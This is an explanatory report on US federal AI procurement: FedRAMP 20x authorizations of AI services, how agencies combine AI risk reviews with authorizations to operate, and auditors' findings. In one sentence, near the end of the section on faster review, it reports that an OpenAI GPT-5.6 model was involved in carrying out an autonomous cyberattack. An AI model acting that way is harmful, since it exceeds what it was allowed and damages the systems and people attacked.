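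GSA (2025) reported in November 2025 that Perplexity, an AI search company, was one of only two services with priority. At the end of December, GSA expected to complete three AI authorizations at the Low level in January. The third was presumably Google's, which FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing dates to 21 January. FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* listing dates Perplexity's authorization to 1 February, at most about two and a half months after GSA's announcement, though Perplexity may have received priority before then.

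These were all pilot authorizations. FedRAMP (2025) had hoped to open a permanent 20x route for Low and Moderate services by the end of March 2026, but it didn't open until 31 August. Nine weeks later, on 2 November, FedRAMP announced that Perplexity had become the first company to earn a full Class C certification. Will reports that at that point there were also seven full certifications in the entry-level Class A and none in Classes B or D. Nearly 100 products had begun the process, including one from Anthropic.

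It is hard to tell how much agencies use these services. FedRAMP's marketplace has listed one agency authorization letter for ChatGPT and two for Gemini. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely but concedes it lacks the data to show this.

FedRAMP finalized the rules behind 20x when it released the Consolidated Rules on 24 June 2026, and its *Propelling Change* (2026) described 20x as "no longer just a pilot". The rules already apply to new 20x certifications and become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, with grace periods for some requirements. FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* gives 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. After that, a new AI service will need to use 20x whether or not it has priority.

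### Does faster review give weaker assurance?

Supporters of 20x argue that Rev5 was slow partly because it required work that did little for security. FedRAMP says the new approach frees security teams from "checkbox compliance and performative security", and that results collected over time give users more confidence in a provider. OpenAI says it didn't have to choose "between speed and rigor", though it has an interest in saying so. The basic argument is sound, since a script can check ten thousand accounts faster and more thoroughly than a person can check fifty.

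But a script only checks what its author wrote it to check. If the provider's check covers employees' accounts but skips contractors', it will pass every day even if contractors log in with weak passwords. Catching such gaps depends largely on the independent assessor. In its review of Phase Two, FedRAMP acknowledged that assessors "faced a lack of clarity regarding the necessary depth and coverage of testing" and needed more guidance. It also listed assessors' review of the code behind the checks among the practices that sped up its work, which suggests that not all assessors reviewed the code. This is the best evidence for the concern, and it applies to the same pilot in which ChatGPT reached Moderate.

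Dropping the sponsor also removed a reviewer. Under Rev5, an agency that planned to use the service would normally examine the evidence before FedRAMP authorized it. Under the AI priority, FedRAMP helped providers prepare, judged their submissions and then encouraged agencies to adopt the services it authorized. Because of the presumption of adequacy, a weakness that FedRAMP missed could affect many agencies.

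FedRAMP responds by monitoring services more closely after certification. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Consolidated Rules require quarterly reports and notice of significant changes, and cut the deadline for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* adds that providers that still don't comply when the last grace periods end on 1 February 2028 will lose their certification. Under M-24-15, FedRAMP can also have a team carry out test attacks on a service at any point during or after authorization. These measures should catch some problems that an annual review would miss, but they don't show how thorough the first assessment was.

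Audits haven't shown how well 20x works. An earlier report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that cloud providers struggled to understand FedRAMP's process and to get timely responses, which supports the case for reform. GAO's *Cloud Service Cybersecurity* (2026) examines how selected agencies carry out key cloud security practices, which is a separate question. A useful test would put the same services through Rev5 and 20x and compare the weaknesses each found, but nobody appears to have published one.

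GSA warned in August 2025 that FedRAMP's "intense focus" on new authorizations would affect the timelines of its other projects.

Even a much slower assessment would not address some of AI's risks, because FedRAMP doesn't judge how a model behaves. According to Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the authorized ChatGPT service in August 2026, weeks after one of them was involved in carrying out an autonomous cyberattack.

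## How do agencies combine AI risk reviews with cloud authorization?

Agencies generally review the AI use and the cloud service separately, and a high-impact tool has to pass both reviews before the agency deploys it. The General Services Administration (GSA), the Department of Energy and the Department of Veterans Affairs connect the two reviews at different points. GSA and Energy both require the chief AI officer's approval for some uses, but neither expressly makes that approval a condition of the authorization to operate. The more common connection is that a security or purchasing review alerts the AI reviewers to a new tool.

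### GSA: AI reviewers check for the ATO

Under a directive GSA (2025) signed on 4 November 2025, system owners register each proposed AI use with the AI Safety Team, a technical group that reports to the CAIO. The team can decide alone on research, product trials and applications that GSA has already approved. Production use also needs the CAIO's approval, and high-impact uses go to GSA's AI governance board for a final decision.

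The same team enforces privacy assessments, ATOs and FedRAMP authorizations, so the AI reviewers check that a tool has its ATO. But the directive doesn't tell the authorizing official to wait for the CAIO's approval. This makes little difference if everyone follows the rules, since a tool needs both approvals, but a program office that never registered its tool might still get an ATO for it. To catch such cases, GSA looks for AI across the agency through ATO reviews, IT purchasing reviews and software requests, according to its *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025).

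Under the plan, the CAIO also reviews production AI jointly with the heads of information security and privacy and the data governance leads. If someone adds AI to an existing IT tool, the tool must go through security authorization again. High-impact uses need an impact statement, a test plan that covers real-world conditions, and an independent evaluation by the CAIO or someone the CAIO picks. Because the CAIO's job includes promoting AI at GSA, the evaluator may not be independent of the effort to increase adoption, even if they are independent of the developers.

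GSA now calls AI "super intelligence" and its Chief AI Officer the "Chief SI Officer" (GSA, *SI governance*, 2026), but the roles look much the same.

### Energy: FedRAMP before purchase, the CAIO before deployment

The Department of Energy puts the cloud review first. In January 2025, the Department of Energy (2025) told OMB that every cloud service its organizations use must have what it calls a "FedRAMP Authorization to Operate". In separate guidance that month, the Department of Energy (2025) barred staff from completing any cloud purchase until an authorizing official had reviewed the FedRAMP authorization and granted an ATO or a similar authorization to use. This is in some tension with M-24-15's limits on making FedRAMP authorization a condition of award. Energy was still updating its processes to match that memo and planned to finish by September 2025.

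The AI review begins during purchasing too. Under the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), the chief information officer's staff ask for a checklist on each AI purchase to see whether the use may be high-impact. If the person responsible can't carry out the minimum practices, the chief AI officer may grant a waiver or end the use.

The Department of Energy added a firmer rule for generative AI on 29 December 2025. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes security officials responsible for FedRAMP compliance, through the ATO, and requires the CAIO's approval before anyone deploys a high-impact use. The CAIO must also approve new high-impact uses of already-approved tools. Otherwise, a tool with an ATO and hundreds of users might be used for riskier work without another review.

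The Energy Department's policy doesn't cover basic or applied research. For open-source and in-house models outside FedRAMP, it calls for an equally rigorous security assessment and risk acceptance "in lieu of a standard ATO". This is hard to reconcile with Circular A-130, unless the department means an ATO under a different name.

### Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security: faster ATOs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets a vendor win a contract before it has FedRAMP certification. VA's *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (28 July 2026) forbids staff to state or imply in a solicitation that a vendor needs an existing certification to compete or win. After the award, the vendor must supply a security assessment report, system diagrams, an asset inventory, vulnerability scans and, where relevant, its progress on the FedRAMP 20x security indicators. The service can't go into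 operation until it meets VA's security authorization requirements.

The memo came with another on issuing authorizations to operate (ATOs) within 60 days. It doesn't waive FedRAMP, because VA promises to keep following OMB's memoranda and M-24-15 still applies to services in scope. The approach gives newer AI companies a chance to compete, but VA may pay for a tool it can't yet use.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) reported in its M-24-10 plan that it was changing its ATO, privacy and IT purchasing processes to send AI projects into its inventory and governance process. Sending a project to AI review is a weaker control than withholding its ATO until the review is finished. The department's *Building the Future* (2025) also calls for an accelerated ATO process for AI tools. Local sites may run pilots with approved tools when headquarters can't offer something similar, but they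 must register the pilots centrally and report the results.

The Department of Homeland Security wants to move to continuous authorization and give AI developers access to systems that are already secure, according to the National Law Review. That should save time, but if a new AI use no longer needs its own authorization to operate (ATO) review, the department will need another way to identify that use.

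### What FedRAMP evidence contributes to the minimum practices

M-25-21 requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, listed in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Agencies can use a FedRAMP package to help with some of these practices, but the package alone can't complete any of them.

| Minimum practice | What FedRAMP evidence can contribute | What the agency still has to do |
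|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Results of security tests on the cloud service | Test the AI on the agency's own task and data |
| Impact assessment | Where data goes and how the vendor protects it | Work out who could be harmed, and how |
| Monitoring for adverse impacts | Reports on security and changes to the service | Track errors and their effects on people |
| Human training | A guide to configuring the service securely | Teach staff when to distrust the output |
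| Human oversight and fail-safes | Access controls and activity logs | Decide who can overrule or stop the AI |
| Appeals | Possibly logs that help reconstruct a decision | Give people a way to contest the outcome |
| Feedback from users | Nothing directly | Collect comments and act on them |

The first row matters most for buyers of general-purpose chatbots. FedRAMP assesses one service for many agencies, while the AI's accuracy depends on what each agency asks it to do. GSA's shared platform, USAi, helps by letting agencies run standard tests on several companies' models and compare their performance, safety and bias, but an agency would still need to test its chosen model on its own cases.

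### A hypothetical example: from summaries to denials

Suppose the benefits agency buys a chat service with a Moderate FedRAMP authorization to summarize claimants' files, and the system it will join is also rated moderate. The authorizing official reuses the FedRAMP package, checks the agency's own settings and connections, and issues an ATO. Caseworkers still read the files and make the decisions, so the summaries probably aren't a "principal basis" for those decisions, which would mean the use isn't high-impact. If busy caseworkers stopped opening the files, the use could become high-impact even if the software stayed the same.

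A year later, a manager wants to use the service to recommend which claims to deny. The servers, the vendor and the files are the same, so the agency can reuse the cloud assessment. The agency should check whether its authorization to operate (ATO) covers the new use, especially if the service will write its recommendations into the claims database.

The agency has to start the AI review almost from scratch. If caseworkers mainly follow the service's recommendations, the use is high-impact, and the agency must complete the minimum practices before deployment. To test the service, the agency could take 1,000 closed files in which the claimant was clearly entitled to benefits. If the service recommends denying 20 of them, its error rate on valid claims is 2%. An agency that handles 50,000 valid claims a year could then expect about 1,000 wrong recommendations a year, and a FedRAMP report would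 not show them.

The agency would then have to decide whether caseworkers can catch enough of these errors. It would also need to train them, set up appeals, assess the impact on claimants and have an accountable official accept the remaining risk. At Energy, this second use would need the CAIO's approval even though the tool already had an ATO. At GSA, it would go to the governance board.

### When the vendor updates the model

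Suppose the vendor replaces the model behind the chat service. The new model is better at most tasks, but on the same 1,000 files it recommends denying 45 valid claims instead of 20.

If a change to a cloud service counts as significant, the vendor must give notice under FedRAMP's rules but generally doesn't need advance approval. The agency may first learn of the change from the vendor's regular reports. If the agency has concerns that may lead it to stop using the service, it must tell FedRAMP and should also tell the vendor, according to FedRAMP's May preview of its 2026 rules.

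These rules are useful if the new model sends data to another company or runs on servers outside the assessed system. They are less useful if the change affects only the model's recommendations, because the service may be as secure as before. An agency that first learned of the change from a quarterly report could already have received about 300 extra wrong recommendations.

The AI memos leave a different gap. M-25-22 suggests a notice clause for new AI features, but the vendor could argue that a new model behind the same chat box isn't a new feature. M-25-21 still requires the agency to monitor a high-impact use, so the agency should eventually notice the extra denials, though perhaps only after claimants begin to appeal.

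A safer contract would explicitly cover model changes and require the vendor to keep the old model available while the agency reruns its test files. GSA's directive helps because it requires system owners to register significant modifications to an AI use, but they can only register changes they know about.

### What auditors have found

Compliance plans are weak evidence of what agencies do. GSA's September 2025 plan still described FedRAMP's 2024 framework for prioritizing AI as if it were operating, eight months after FedRAMP had taken it down. FedScoop compared the 2025 plans with the previous year's and found that the Energy Department had repeated its complaints about data and IT infrastructure almost word for word. One complaint was that staff couldn't get the latest AI tools because the services were waiting for FedRAMP authorization.

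According to Energy's plan, authorization doesn't fully solve the problem because government versions of cloud services have fewer features than commercial ones, and Energy's own cloud security practices add delay after FedRAMP approves a service.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 12 agencies that had reported using or planning to use generative AI. Officials at ten of them said that existing federal policy might not account for generative AI or could hinder its adoption. That figure covers privacy, cybersecurity, purchasing and other rules, so it doesn't measure problems with FedRAMP specifically. Officials at GSA, NASA and VA reported delays in acquiring commercial products because of the time it took to get FedRAMP authorizations.

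The true number is probably higher than three, because Energy, another of the 12 agencies, made the same complaint in its own plans. Even GSA, which houses FedRAMP, was among the three. But these are officials' accounts, not measurements of the delays. GAO also finished its work in July 2025, before FedRAMP authorized any of the AI services it prioritized under 20x.

Agencies planned more AI despite the obstacles. At the 11 agencies with inventories, reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. More than half of those 282 were still being planned, purchased or developed.

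Later findings suggest that agencies are short of people to do the AI reviews. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) examines how agencies buy AI. ExecutiveGov reports that officials told GAO they had limited access to experts who could evaluate vendors' proposals and assess how well AI systems perform. An agency without such experts can reuse a FedRAMP package fairly easily but will struggle to test a model on benefit claims.

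Human oversight also takes staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the Agriculture Department. If other agencies are in the same position, having a caseworker check an AI system's output may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

Some agencies also have gaps in their governance. The Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded in September 2026 that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Homeland Security had a CAIO, working groups and an AI strategy, but its inspector general found that it hadn't carried out the strategy effectively, as Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports. Better agency procedures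 may not be enough to protect privacy, because GAO found that as of January 2026 OMB's guidance didn't fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in using AI.

### Did agencies meet the April 2026 deadline?

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or safely stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. It reported that Labor, NASA, VA, State, GSA and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Other agencies had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Homeland Security and the Justice Department were among those behind.

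Homeland Security updated its public inventory in July, more than three months late. It has over 50 high-impact uses, and it had generally filled in the sections on their safeguards. But several entries raise doubts:

- Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travelers wasn't high-impact after all. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had previously entered.
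- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader back to pilot status and removed its safeguard entries, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. Limited pilots can be exempt from the minimum practices.
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. The previous inventory had it as not yet deployed.
- The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked appeals as not applicable.

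ICE also retired two high-impact tools, one that scored how likely noncitizens were to abscond and another that screened résumés. The inventory doesn't show whether the April deadline contributed to these retirements.

The department reports these entries itself, so neither a completed field nor an empty one proves whether anyone carried out the safeguard. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, reasonably argues that the decisions needing the most explanation came with the least. According to GAO, M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and each determination about high-impact AI.

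There is less evidence on waivers. GSA had issued none when it published its plan in September 2025, but agencies had little need for them then because the deadline was still six months away. CAIOs must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with a justification and supporting evidence. An agency can avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a use isn't high-impact, which gives it a reason to reclassify difficult cases.
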